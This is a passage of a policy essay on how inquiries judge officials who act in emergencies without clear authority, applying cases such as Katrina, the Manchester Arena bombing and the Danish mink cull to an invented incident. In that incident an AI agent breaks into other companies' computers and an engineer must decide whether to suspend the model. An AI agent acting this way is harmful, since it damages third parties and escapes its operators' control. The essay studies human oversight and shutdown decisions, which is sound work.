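The department argued that the annex applied only to disasters that came with little or no notice. The House Select Committee replied that, under the text, a catastrophe might come that way but did not have to. The committee also said that the power to send help without a request came from the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. It noted that FEMA had used this power in 1992 to ship supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai before local officials asked.

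The committee's approval of the officials on the scene was more limited. They had made "difficult decisions", but separately and without coordination, so the government "stumbled" into the right approach. When they sent help without a request, they still had to notify the state and work with it. The committee wanted the Secretary to make one clear decision at the outset, which would have given everyone below him permission to act.

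Brown lost his role in the relief operation and resigned from FEMA two weeks after the storm hit. Chertoff stayed in office until 2009. Most House Democrats refused to take part in the inquiry, so the members who judged him severely were nearly all from his own party, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as partisan.

The Coast Guard did much better. Its crews and those working with them rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people. The House Select Committee found that its response saved many lives, though its coordination with other responders could improve. Coast Guard doctrine tells commanders at the scene to act on their own initiative, but the crews already had the authority to do so, because a federal statute lets the Coast Guard do whatever is necessary to rescue people endangered by a flood. Their success therefore doesn't show how well pre-agreed intent works when officials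 lack clear authority.

When Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen replaced Brown as coordinator, the department took almost two weeks to recognize that the post did not let him spend federal money or direct other agencies. It then had to appoint him to a second post that gave him both powers. Allen became head of the Coast Guard the following year.

### Manchester Arena: one night, two verdicts

At 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in a foyer of the Manchester Arena as the audience was leaving a concert. The force duty officer of Greater Manchester Police, an inspector in the control room, had command until more senior officers could take over. He knew there had been an explosion with many casualties, and early reports also suggested gunfire. At 10:47 he declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to terrorists who move about shooting people.

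He had the authority to declare the operation. Under the plan, commanders divide the scene into zones by level of danger, and responders without protective equipment and special training stay out of the most dangerous ones. Applied strictly, the plan would have meant clearing the foyer, where unarmed police officers, arena staff, members of the public and a paramedic were helping the injured. He let them stay without explicit authorization to do so, and he did not tell the ambulance or fire services that he had declared the operation.

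The first review came within a year. Andy Burnham, the Mayor of Greater Manchester, had asked Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service, to examine the response. The Kerslake Report (2018) praised the duty officer for using his judgement and letting people stay with the casualties. Kerslake's panel even thought it fortunate that the ambulance service had not heard about the declaration, because the service might otherwise have withdrawn its paramedics.

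Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, led the later public inquiry. In the second volume of his report, published in November 2022, he treated the duty officer's silence as a serious failure. The emergency services never reached a shared understanding of the scene. A fire officer who could not reach the duty officer by telephone sent crews to gather at a station miles away, and the fire service took more than two hours to get to the Arena. Only three paramedics entered the foyer while casualties were still there. Saunders found that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been adequate.

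Kerslake's terms of reference excluded whether anyone who died could have survived, so his panel could consider the benefit of leaving helpers in the room without weighing any death against it. Saunders had medical experts to examine each death and, unlike Kerslake, had the legal power to make witnesses answer under oath. The duty officer told the public inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration to himself because he feared the other services would pull their people out. Saunders did not accept that as a justification.

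The two reports therefore judged different parts of the same conduct. Letting people stay with the injured is still easy to defend, and the duty officer could have reversed it with one instruction if a gunman had appeared. His silence is much harder to defend, because he made a choice for the ambulance and fire commanders that they were entitled to make themselves, knowing the facts. If he feared they would withdraw, he could have told them about the declaration and explained why he thought the foyer was safe enough.

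Saunders directed much of his criticism at the police force. The duty officer had far too many tasks, and earlier exercises had shown his superiors that whoever held the post would be overloaded. Saunders could not discipline the officer. But the officer's account of the night, which an official report had praised more than four years earlier, has now been publicly criticised, and he has little means of responding.

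### The Danish mink cull

Denmark's mink cull comes closest to a case of officials acting on an agreed purpose without legal authority. In autumn 2020 the coronavirus was spreading through mink farms, and the country's infectious disease institute warned that a variant from the animals might make future vaccines less effective. On 4 November, the day after a meeting of senior ministers, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers had to kill every mink in the country, more than 15 million animals.

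The law allowed the authorities to cull infected herds and those near them, but not healthy herds elsewhere. Officials in the food ministry and its agency had reason to know this, but they carried out the announcement anyway. The agency wrote to farmers, and police officers telephoned them using a script that presented the cull as compulsory. Farmers who killed their animals quickly could expect a bonus.

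Within days the government admitted that it had lacked legal authority, and the food minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned two weeks after the announcement. In late December, when nearly all the animals were already dead, parliament passed a law that supplied a legal basis and temporarily banned mink farming. The law helped the state settle compensation with the farmers, which the state expected to cost billions of kroner, but it could not restore the choice they would have had in November if the police had told them the truth.

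The judge-led Mink Commission reported in June 2022. It found that Frederiksen's statement at the press conference was grossly misleading, but that she had not known the legal basis was missing. It was harsher towards officials. Danish civil servants must warn a minister who proposes something unlawful, and must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful. The commission concluded that ten officials had breached their duties seriously enough for the state to consider action against them.

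The consequences were much milder than those words suggested. The most senior official in the Prime Minister's Office received a warning. The national police chief stood aside during a disciplinary inquiry and later returned to his post. A parliamentary majority formally criticized Frederiksen, and an allied party forced an early election, which she won.

The Danish officials knew what their leaders wanted because the Prime Minister had said it on television. The aim was serious, the danger seemed urgent, and a senior politician had publicly taken responsibility, but none of this gave the food agency a power that parliament had withheld. British judges would have called the instruction ultra vires. Knowing the purpose made the officials' position worse, because they had the time and the lawyers to find out that the agency lacked the power.

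### Which factors went with a favourable verdict

| Act | Authority | Could it be undone? | Did others learn of it promptly? | Record | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing all aircraft, 2001 | General duty to run the airspace safely | Yes | Yes, the order went to every facility | Recorded calls | About 4,500 safe landings | Praise |
| Andrews fighters, 2001 | Second-hand instructions outside the chain of command | The launch, yes; a shooting, no | No, NORAD apparently did not know | Instructions by telephone relay | No shots | No blame |
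| Waiting after Katrina, 2005 | Clear powers, used late or not at all | No, the lost time was gone | Slowly | Plentiful documents | Deaths and long suffering | Severe criticism |
| Coast Guard rescues, 2005 | A standing statute | Not an issue | Partly | Not an issue | More than 33,000 people rescued or evacuated | Praise, with one reservation |
| Manchester duty officer, 2017 | Command under the plan, but no explicit permission to depart from it | Letting people stay, yes; the delay, no | No | Reasons explained later | A probably avoidable death | Praise in 2018, severe criticism in 2022 |
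| Mink cull, 2020 | None for healthy herds far from infection | No | Farmers received false information | Documents, but some text messages gone | The end of an industry | Severe criticism |

The committee condemned Chertoff for leaving his powers unused even though he had a clear legal basis to act, while Wherley was not hurt by lacking one. Only the Danish inquiry made legal authority the central question. One reason is that it was an inquiry by lawyers into whether the government had followed the law, but the nature of the act matters too. Sliney gave instructions to pilots and controllers who already took instructions from his agency, whereas the Danish officials ordered private citizens to destroy their property. Judging from these few cases, legal authority matters most when an official compels outsiders, and inquiries more readily forgive a gap in it when he directs people who already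 work under him.

Inquiries tended to judge officials less harshly when their actions could be reversed. The aircraft grounded on September 11 could fly again within days, whereas the mink cull could not be undone. Wherley is the exception, because he escaped criticism even though his pilots could have done something irreversible. But they never fired, so the commissioners did not have to decide whether he should have given them that discretion.

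Telling others promptly seems to be the factor officials can control most. Sliney could not have carried out his order without announcing it to everyone it affected. Boston's controllers broke a reporting rule to tell the military sooner, and nobody held it against them. The Manchester officer departed from a plan without telling others, and his silence damaged his reputation. The Katrina committee also wanted officials who sent help without a request to notify the state. Inquiries seem more willing to forgive officials who skip an approval than those who fail to inform their partners.

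Written records did more to make verdicts accurate than to make them favourable. Military officials had testified that the air defence sector learned at 9:24 that American Flight 77 had been hijacked. The 9/11 Commission used the sector's log and tapes to show that this was wrong. The log entry for that minute gave the tail number of a different plane, American Flight 11. The Commission's staff criticised such inaccurate accounts more harshly than anything the operational staff did on the day of the attacks.

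Records also protect people whose authority rests on a conversation. The Vice President said he had approved shooting down hijacked airliners on the basis of an earlier call with the President, but investigators found no document that confirmed the call. People taking notes near him had not mentioned it. After he gave the order, Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, suggested that he call the President to confirm it. He called at 10:18, and an aide on the President's plane noted the approval at 10:20, which gave the order a firm record. In Denmark, by contrast, the Prime Minister and some of her closest officials had set their phones to delete text messages after 30 days. Technicians could not recover the messages, and this led critics to suspect wrongdoing.

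The verdicts followed outcomes more closely than anything else, with inquiries praising officials whose choices ended well and severely criticising those whose choices ended badly. Wherley and the officers who withheld the shooting order made opposite choices, but neither choice had any effect, and none of them was blamed. The two Manchester reports show how strongly outcomes influence verdicts. The duty officer's conduct and the number of dead were the same in both. But once Saunders had evidence that a better response would probably have saved a man's life, the duty officer's silence, which Kerslake's panel had thought fortunate, looked like a grave mistake.

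That does not prove the inquiries were unfair. A good decision is more likely to end well, and harm gives investigators a proper reason to look harder for its causes. But an official cannot know the outcome when she decides, and psychologists have shown that people who know how things turned out judge the same decision differently.

### What four inquiries cannot show

These four cases don't show how much each factor mattered. Sliney's landing order was reversible, open, on record, successful and close to his ordinary work, so any of these could explain the praise. All four cases are also famous, and their fame depends partly on how they ended. If the order had caused a collision over Chicago, the commissioners would probably have spent more than a few minutes on Gorton's question about whose decision it was.

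Governments also hold inquiries mostly after disasters. When people have died, investigators ask who could have done more, and officials who waited look bad. No government sets up a national inquiry when an official exceeds her powers by stopping something that might have been harmless. She may instead face a disciplinary panel or a lawsuit, or lose her next promotion, and the public never hears of it. The Katrina report's praise for initiative therefore makes it look safer for officials than it is. In Denmark, the only one of the four cases where the main complaint was that officials had done too much, the inquiry judged them severely.

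None of the four verdicts above concerned a company employee who acted without clear authority. Saunders's first volume, on security at the Manchester Arena, did examine the venue's operator, SMG, its contractor Showsec and individual Showsec stewards, but criticized them for missing chances to stop the bomber. Investigations of AI incidents have so far been too narrow to provide such a verdict. The outside analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, covered a single week. An engineer who stops a model therefore relies on analogies from air traffic control and policing.

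### The three acts before an inquiry

The engineer's suspension of the model looks most like the landing order. Both stop an activity that can start again, and both extend a smaller step that the person on duty takes routinely, provided the company lets its engineers suspend single accounts. The resemblance would be closer if she announced the suspension to customers and colleagues as she made it. She should also write down what she knew at the time, because an inquiry would otherwise have to reconstruct it from people's memories. But an inquiry might judge the same decision much more harshly if a hospital patient died because the model was off and the agent turned out to be harmless.

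The Manchester case supports her second act, telling the agency. She may want to wait until she understands what the agent is doing, or fear that officials will overreact. The duty officer gave much the same reason for his silence, and it did not excuse him. However, every partner he failed to tell was a public service with a duty to respond, and none of the facts was a trade secret. The case therefore supports giving the agency a short, early warning about the systems under attack, but it does not justify handing over customers' files.

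The agency official's order to the cloud provider resembles the mink cull, because he would be telling a private business that it must do something, for a good purpose, under a power he may not have. The Danish police officers who read out the script were not among the ten officials whom the Mink Commission wanted the state to pursue, which is some comfort to a junior official following written instructions. But the agency official has no script, and nobody above him wrote the order, so any false claim of authority would be his own. If a colleague has told him that the director wants the servers off, he is also in Wherley's position, and he should follow Bolten's suggestion to keep ringing until he reaches someone who can confirm the instruction, and to note the time.

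## How fear of blame discourages initiative

Blame avoidance means choosing the course that exposes the decision-maker to the least blame, whether or not it serves the public best. Few people who act on an intent statement will ever face a national inquiry, but the company's engineer has a manager, colleagues and promotion prospects to consider, and the agency's duty officer has a director who follows the news. If they expect more blame for acting wrongly than for waiting, even a clear statement of purpose may not persuade them to act. Leaders also avoid blame, and their choices affect how much of it reaches the person on shift.

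### Why leaders fear blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to actual or possible losses than to gains. Politicians who fear blame therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, shift responsibility to others, find scapegoats or join the winning side. Weaver's *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Brookings, 2013) added that people are susceptible to how others frame an issue. If a shutdown proved needless, critics would talk about a hospital that lost its service, and an engineer's explanation that it was meant to contain the AI would probably sound weak in comparison.

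Some evidence supports Weaver's claim. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, cite research in which English voters punished local politicians more for poor services than they rewarded them for good ones. But according to the research note *On credit and blame*, scholars often invoke the motives of claiming credit and avoiding blame without understanding them well. It is safer to treat blame avoidance as a common tendency than as a law of political behaviour.

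In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood divided blame avoidance into three kinds of strategy. Officeholders using presentational strategies try to control what the public hears by making excuses, changing the subject or keeping quiet. Those using agency strategies arrange formal responsibilities so that somebody else is in charge when things go wrong. Those using policy strategies choose rules or courses of action that leave little to blame them for, such as strictly following a fixed procedure. In an AI company, for example, a spokesman might call an incident "contained", the chief executive might leave shutdown decisions to the engineer on call, and managers might adopt whatever checklist their competitors use.

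Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between officeholders preparing in advance to avoid blame and reacting once a scandal has begun. Leaders write an intent statement before a crisis, so they have time to consider who will take the blame if things go badly.

### How an intent statement can push blame down

Leaders can sign a statement of purpose that nobody could oppose, list no measures, and leave the rest to the person on shift. They can then take credit if she stops a dangerous agent, say she misread their intent if she cuts off a hospital over a false alarm, and say she ignored it if she waits and harm follows. The two leaders in the invented case may not have planned this, but their statement would allow it.

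Machiavelli recommended this tactic: "Princes should delegate to others the enactment of unpopular measures". Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) quoted his advice in *Shifting the Blame* and tested whether it works. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, and each group shared 20 points worth about $2.40 apiece. Player A could divide the points equally, or keep nine, give nine to player B and leave one each for two receivers. In some sessions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who had to make it. In some sessions, one of the receivers could then spend one of her own points to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

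When A chose the unequal split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and B chose the same split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. A players seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and A players delegated more often as they gained experience.

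In another version, A could leave the choice to a die. If the die produced the unequal split, receivers took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when A had handed the choice to B. Leaders who install an automatic shutdown may therefore keep more of the blame for its mistakes than leaders who leave the decision to an engineer. A game with a die is very different from an emergency in a data centre, but the result suggests that leaders have a selfish reason to prefer an engineer on shift, even for incidents that move too fast for people to decide.

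The participants were students dividing small sums, not chief executives, and A did not give B a statement of purpose that they could later disagree about. James and colleagues ran an experiment closer to politics. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary town. They told one group that local politicians managed the repairs, a second that a unit inside the local government did, and a third that a private company did. They told a fourth group nothing about who managed the repairs. Everyone then rated how much the politicians were to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

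| What participants learned | Average blame of the politicians |
|---|---|
| Politicians managed the repairs | 80.6 |
| A private company managed them | 77.9 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| Nothing about who managed them | 75.4 |

Politicians who delegated inside the government received about four points less blame than those who managed the work themselves. Hiring a company reduced blame by less, and that reduction could have been due to chance. None of the arrangements led to less blame than telling people nothing. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that hiring a company reduced blame, though such effects were usually weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea. Marvel and Girth (2015), in *Citizen Attributions of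 Blame in Third-Party Governance*, tested whether citizens blame politicians less when more people stand between the politicians and a failed service, and found mixed support. Outside the laboratory, leaders seem able to shift some blame by delegating, but much less than the Zurich players did.

Superiors who try too visibly to shift blame may make things worse for themselves. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* found that where there was room to shift blame, recipients punished an unfair decision more heavily if a spokesperson announced it, and punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson. Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A director who publicly takes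 responsibility for her duty officer's mistake may therefore help herself as well as him.

The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes a study in which Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan gave elected officials data on how well public services were performing. The officials became more willing to hold managers responsible only when the data showed poor results.

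Leaders who cannot shift blame so easily may refuse to delegate. L. Burton Brender, a US Army officer, made this point about mission command in an article that the military magazine Salute republished. Army officers answer for everything their units do, and he reports that the armour officers chosen for battalion command in 2015 had the top rating on about four and a half of five evaluations. An officer who needs a nearly perfect record has good reason not to give subordinates the freedom to spoil it. At an AI company, a chief executive who expects to escape blame may delegate carelessly, while a head of infrastructure who expects to lose his job over an engineer's mistake may insist on approving everything.

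### Judging a decision after the result is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who demonstrated it, drew the idea partly from a history of Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, he recalls how that book explained why Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander, was blamed for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

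*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the original experiments. In one, students read about fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. There were four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, and a fifth was told nothing about the result. People who had been told of an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not the report was true, and were largely unaware that this had influenced them. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* also describes the design.

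Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the bias among 890 people in 2021, but the other two attempts failed. After one of those failures, Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Fischhoff's experiment was hard to replicate. An engineer should probably expect some hindsight bias from her reviewers, but nobody can tell her how much.

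The evidence for outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, looks firmer. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people and found the same effect. Each person in the new version saw only one kind of result, so the effect did not depend on comparing good and bad results.

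The receivers in Zurich also judged by results. They took 1.31 points from a player whose delegate chose the unequal split, but only 0.24 from one whose delegate chose the equal split, although both players had done the same thing. The two official reports on the Manchester duty officer suggest that experienced reviewers can do the same. The engineer therefore has to expect people to judge her partly by facts she could not have known.

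### Managers who protect themselves

Officials seem to change their decisions to avoid blame. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the option he thinks best for the organization in favour of one that protects him better. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

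Most of the managers' examples involved avoiding unpleasantness. One manager kept a senior colleague in his post to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, though an outsider was better qualified. Avoiding conflict made up 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors 19%. Most of the managers did not consider legal consequences an important motive, so protection from lawsuits may do less to encourage an official on duty to act than lawyers expect.

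When Artinger and colleagues asked managers for remedies, 49% of those who answered wanted more information or more resources. An engineer who has to decide within half an hour can get neither. The researchers put more weight on how a team treats failure. Managers whose teams looked for the causes of failures instead of someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions, a moderate correlation of −0.31. Together, all the factors the researchers measured accounted for about 13% of the differences between managers in reported defensive decisions.

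These figures depend on what managers were willing to admit. The invitation also passed down from boss to boss, and those who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. The researchers therefore think the true numbers are higher. But they did not ask about emergencies, and a manager who avoids an awkward conversation about staffing might behave differently when an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers.

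*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) examined psychological safety, the shared belief that people on a team can admit mistakes without humiliation or punishment. A leader whom staff saw as authentic could make up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference to the number of defensive decisions where it was already present. In what they call a first estimate, the researchers found that defensive decisions cost the organization opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) raises the fair objection that the hypotheses seem to test for correlation, not causation. For example, a team that makes few defensive decisions may feel safe because its work has been going well.

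### The threshold for acting

A little algebra can explain why an official who fears blame waits too long. Suppose the engineer thinks the emergency is real with probability *p*. If she acts and it isn't real, she receives blame *F* for a false alarm. If she waits and it is real, she receives blame *M* for missing it. Assume for now that nobody blames her when she guesses right.

- If she acts, she can expect blame of (1 − *p*) × *F*.
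- If she waits, she can expect blame of *p* × *M*.

She gains by acting only if (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, or equivalently if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). The same formula gives the public's threshold if *F* and *M* measure the harm to everyone instead of the blame on her. All the numbers below are invented.

| Whose costs | False alarm | Missed emergency | Better to act when *p* exceeds |
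|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The engineer's | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The engineer's, after her company cuts the blame for false alarms | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |

Suppose she puts the probability at 30%. The expected harm to the public is 29.7 if she waits and 0.7 if she acts, so the public would want her to act at once. Her own threshold is 80%, so she waits. If the company reduces the blame for a false alarm to 0.25, she acts. But at 10% she would still wait, even though the expected harm is 9.9 if she waits and 0.9 if she acts.

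Her threshold depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of blame. To bring it down to 1%, the company would have to blame her 99 times as much for a missed emergency as for a false alarm. It could do that by forgiving false alarms almost completely or by punishing missed emergencies severely. Harsher punishment would probably backfire, since engineers could avoid the night shift or avoid looking closely at alerts they might later have to explain.

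The engineer may face little blame for waiting because the decision was not clearly hers. When A chose the unequal split himself in the Zurich game, receivers took only 0.75 points from B, who had no say. An engineer without explicit authorization can likewise say that her superiors didn't answer the telephone. An intent statement weakens that excuse, because her leaders have told her what they want. If the statement also lists the measures she may take and accepts false alarms in advance, it reduces her blame for acting as well. A vague statement may increase *M* without changing *F*. If *M* rose from 1 to 4 in the example, her threshold would fall from 80% to 50%. She would act more often but face at least as much blame as before for either mistake, while her leaders could use the statement to show their good intentions.

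The simple model also assumes that people recognize a real emergency after the engineer has stopped it. If she suspends the AI model before the agent does any damage, the incident may look like a false alarm. Suppose there is an even chance of that. Then, even if she is certain that the emergency is real, her expected blame is 2 (half of 4) for acting now and 1 for waiting, so an engineer who cared only about blame would never act. A company that investigates only disasters will rarely learn that an engineer prevented one. It can reduce this problem by investigating every suspension, including those where no harm occurred, and publishing what the agent was about to do.

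The model leaves out duty, courage and loyalty. Many engineers would stop a dangerous system whatever the consequences for themselves, and officials in several of the inquiries acted without stopping to calculate. Nobody has measured *F* and *M* for people who supervise AI agents, so the model cannot predict how often they would wait. It also allows only two options, but the engineer could suspend a single account while she keeps calling. A step she can soon reverse has a smaller *F*, so she needs less certainty to take it.

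### When fear of blame protects the public

Fear of blame also stops people from acting recklessly, so a company would be wrong to remove it altogether. In the Zurich experiments without delegation, 35% of players chose the equal split when nobody could punish them, and 63% did when somebody could. Brender's example of audacity gone wrong is George Custer, who was known for his daring in the American Civil War. In 1876 he abandoned his superior's plan because he thought the enemy had seen him and would escape. He attacked a force of thousands, which killed him and nearly everyone with him. An officer more afraid of blame might have waited.

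An official's threshold is too low when the blame for a false alarm, relative to the blame for a missed emergency, is smaller than the public harm from each would justify. Suppose that hospitals depend on the model, and that the public harm is 60 for a needless suspension and 40 for a missed emergency. The public's threshold is then 60%. Suppose also that the company has promised to forgive almost every false alarm but would dismiss an engineer who missed a real emergency, so that her *F* is 1 and her *M* is 9. She would suspend the model whenever the probability of an emergency was above 10%. At a probability of 30%, suspending it would cause an expected harm of 42, while leaving it running would cause an expected harm of 12.

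This could happen soon after a disaster, when politicians and journalists are asking why nobody acted, or when the people harmed by a false alarm cannot complain, for instance because the incident is secret. Artinger and colleagues point out that avoiding blame does not always mean being cautious. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some managers bought investments they thought overvalued because everyone else was buying them. Similarly, if several AI companies had suspended their models over the same rumour, an engineer at another company might suspend hers to avoid being the only one who hadn't.

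The right amount of forgiveness therefore depends on the act. A company can safely forgive nearly every needless pause of an internal test, but it should be stricter about needless suspensions of a released model. Fear of blame is most useful when the agency's official wants to order the cloud provider to disconnect the servers, because the public may want the threshold for that order to be high.

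Companies and agencies can keep this restraint without punishing honest mistakes. Artinger and colleagues recommend that organizations reward the quality of the decision process rather than the result, because the decision-maker cannot control the result. Under this approach, an engineer would not be blamed for a false alarm if she had checked what she could in the time available, chosen the narrowest step that would work and told the people affected. She would be blamed if she had skipped an easy check. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly does this, since a responder who pauses because she cannot show that an alert is false has followed the rule.

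Outcome bias makes it hard to judge a decision by what was known at the time, because reviewers usually know the outcome before they read the log. A company could give the log to someone who doesn't know the outcome and ask them to write down whether the decision was reasonable before they learn what the agent was actually doing. This would be difficult after a famous incident, but for an ordinary false alarm that nobody outside the company has heard of, it would take one colleague an hour or two.

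## Who answers afterwards, and what protects the person who acted

A reviewer who reads the log without knowing the outcome can judge whether a decision was reasonable, but she must also work out who made it. A duty officer acting on an intent statement chooses how to carry out a purpose that someone else set. If the result is bad, each can blame the other. Armies have argued about this longer than most organizations, because they give subordinates wide freedom and still expect commanders to answer for what those subordinates do.

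### Command responsibility and the Brereton report

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes a superior criminally liable for war crimes he failed to prevent or punish. An American military commission applied it to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops massacred civilians in Manila in 1945. Prosecutors did not accuse him of ordering the killings or even of knowing about them, according to O'Neill's *Mission Command and Command Responsibility*, an essay for British Army leaders. Yamashita said he could not have controlled his troops in the circumstances. The commission convicted him anyway, and the Americans executed him in 1946.

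Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets a more exact test. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable measures within his power. To be liable, a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. These rules would not apply to an agency head whose duty officer disconnected the wrong servers, but they are the most developed account of what superiors still owe after letting subordinates decide.

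Major General Paul Brereton, an army reservist and judge, examined the conduct of Australian special forces in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. His inquiry was not a trial and found nobody guilty, but his report, released in November 2020, found credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. Most were prisoners, and none died in a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. In some cases, patrol commanders (corporals or sergeants) had apparently told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Brereton noted that the juniors complied partly because they had been trained to carry out a superior's intent.

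Brereton held that responsibility lay "overwhelmingly" with the patrol commanders, according to the extracts in Stephen Hare's *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces*. He found no evidence that officers above them had known of the killings, and did not think those officers had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. He reasoned that few people would have imagined elite soldiers behaving this way and that close supervision was inconsistent with mission command. He still held the task group's officers morally responsible for what happened under their command, whatever they knew, and recommended a review of their awards. He did not extend that responsibility to higher headquarters, which lacked operational command, or to the government, which nobody had warned of the risk.

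In the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, rejects the second reason. "Mission command may decentralise decision-making, but it does not decentralise accountability," he writes. He argues that a commander need not watch every act but must have systems that can detect wrongdoing, and is accountable if they fail. White is right that delegation cannot excuse the person who chose to delegate, since that person could have added checks. His comparison with Yamashita is less fair, because Brereton was saying that the officers had little reason to be suspicious, not that they had lost control of their troops.

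That is a factual claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. In their *Final Report to the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence*, Thom, Cornall and Black (2023) collected warning signs from Brereton's own evidence that should perhaps have reached senior officers. Reports of fighting were formulaic, and surveillance aircraft typically left the target once the patrol arrived. Many of the dead had been unarmed or had carried only a pistol, a grenade or a radio. Officers tended to dismiss complaints from local elders as enemy propaganda. The panel concluded that if nobody senior knew, that was itself an organizational failure.

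The chief of the Australian Defence Force began reviewing commanders' awards in early 2021, stopped in June at a minister's direction and later resumed, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). In 2024 the government withdrew honours from a small number of officers. Thom and colleagues thought the most senior leaders should also have told their troops that they collectively accepted some of the responsibility. The panel thought this failure had caused anger among soldiers and veterans that would last a long time. The head of an AI company who signed an intent statement and then let an engineer take all the blame could expect the same reaction from everyone else on call.

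American company law contains a weaker version of White's argument. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, directors can be liable to the company if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or knowingly ignored its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that senior managers owe a similar duty. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith. A chief executive who carelessly failed to check whether the engineer on shift could reach anyone, or could stop a model, would probably not be liable.

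### Many hands and one minister

Far more than two people contribute when an AI emergency goes badly. Somebody gave the agent its network access, somebody wrote a roster with no deputies, and the head of security left his phone in another room. In a 1980 article, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for it.

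Thompson judged people by whether their own act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted out of ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organization. The first can be unfair to a leader who could not have affected the result, and it lets everyone else off. The second ignores the differences between what members did. He also distrusted leaders who publicly "take responsibility", because this can stop people asking questions before they get answers.

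Under Thompson's approach, the chief executive answers for what happened that night if she turned her phone off without naming a deputy, but not merely because of her rank.

Under Britain's more hierarchical convention, ministers are answerable to Parliament for everything their departments do. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of Crichel Down, farmland that the state had bought compulsorily for bombing practice. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the Commons when a minister must defend a civil servant. The last column below shows how his rules apply to the invented case.

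| What the official did | What the minister must do | When it might cover the agency's duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an explicit order | Protect the official | Only if he had reached the director |
| Acted properly in line with the minister's policy | Protect and defend the official in the same way | If he asked the cloud provider to help, as the intent statement implied |
| Made a mistake that raised no important policy issue or serious claim to individual rights | Admit the mistake and accept responsibility to Parliament | If he gave the provider a wrong server address and soon corrected it |
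| Did something blameworthy without the minister's knowledge or approval | Explain it to Parliament, with no duty to defend the official | If he claimed a power that he knew he did not have |

The rule on acting in line with policy is the nearest thing in British practice to a promise that a superior will back someone who follows agreed intent. But it is only a convention, and the minister already knows how things turned out when she decides whether the official acted "properly". Experience in the armed forces is discouraging. Prospect's *Why senior figures should be very worried*, an article about Britain's inquiry into killings in Afghanistan, says that in scandal after scandal junior personnel have faced disgrace while officers have tended to escape it.

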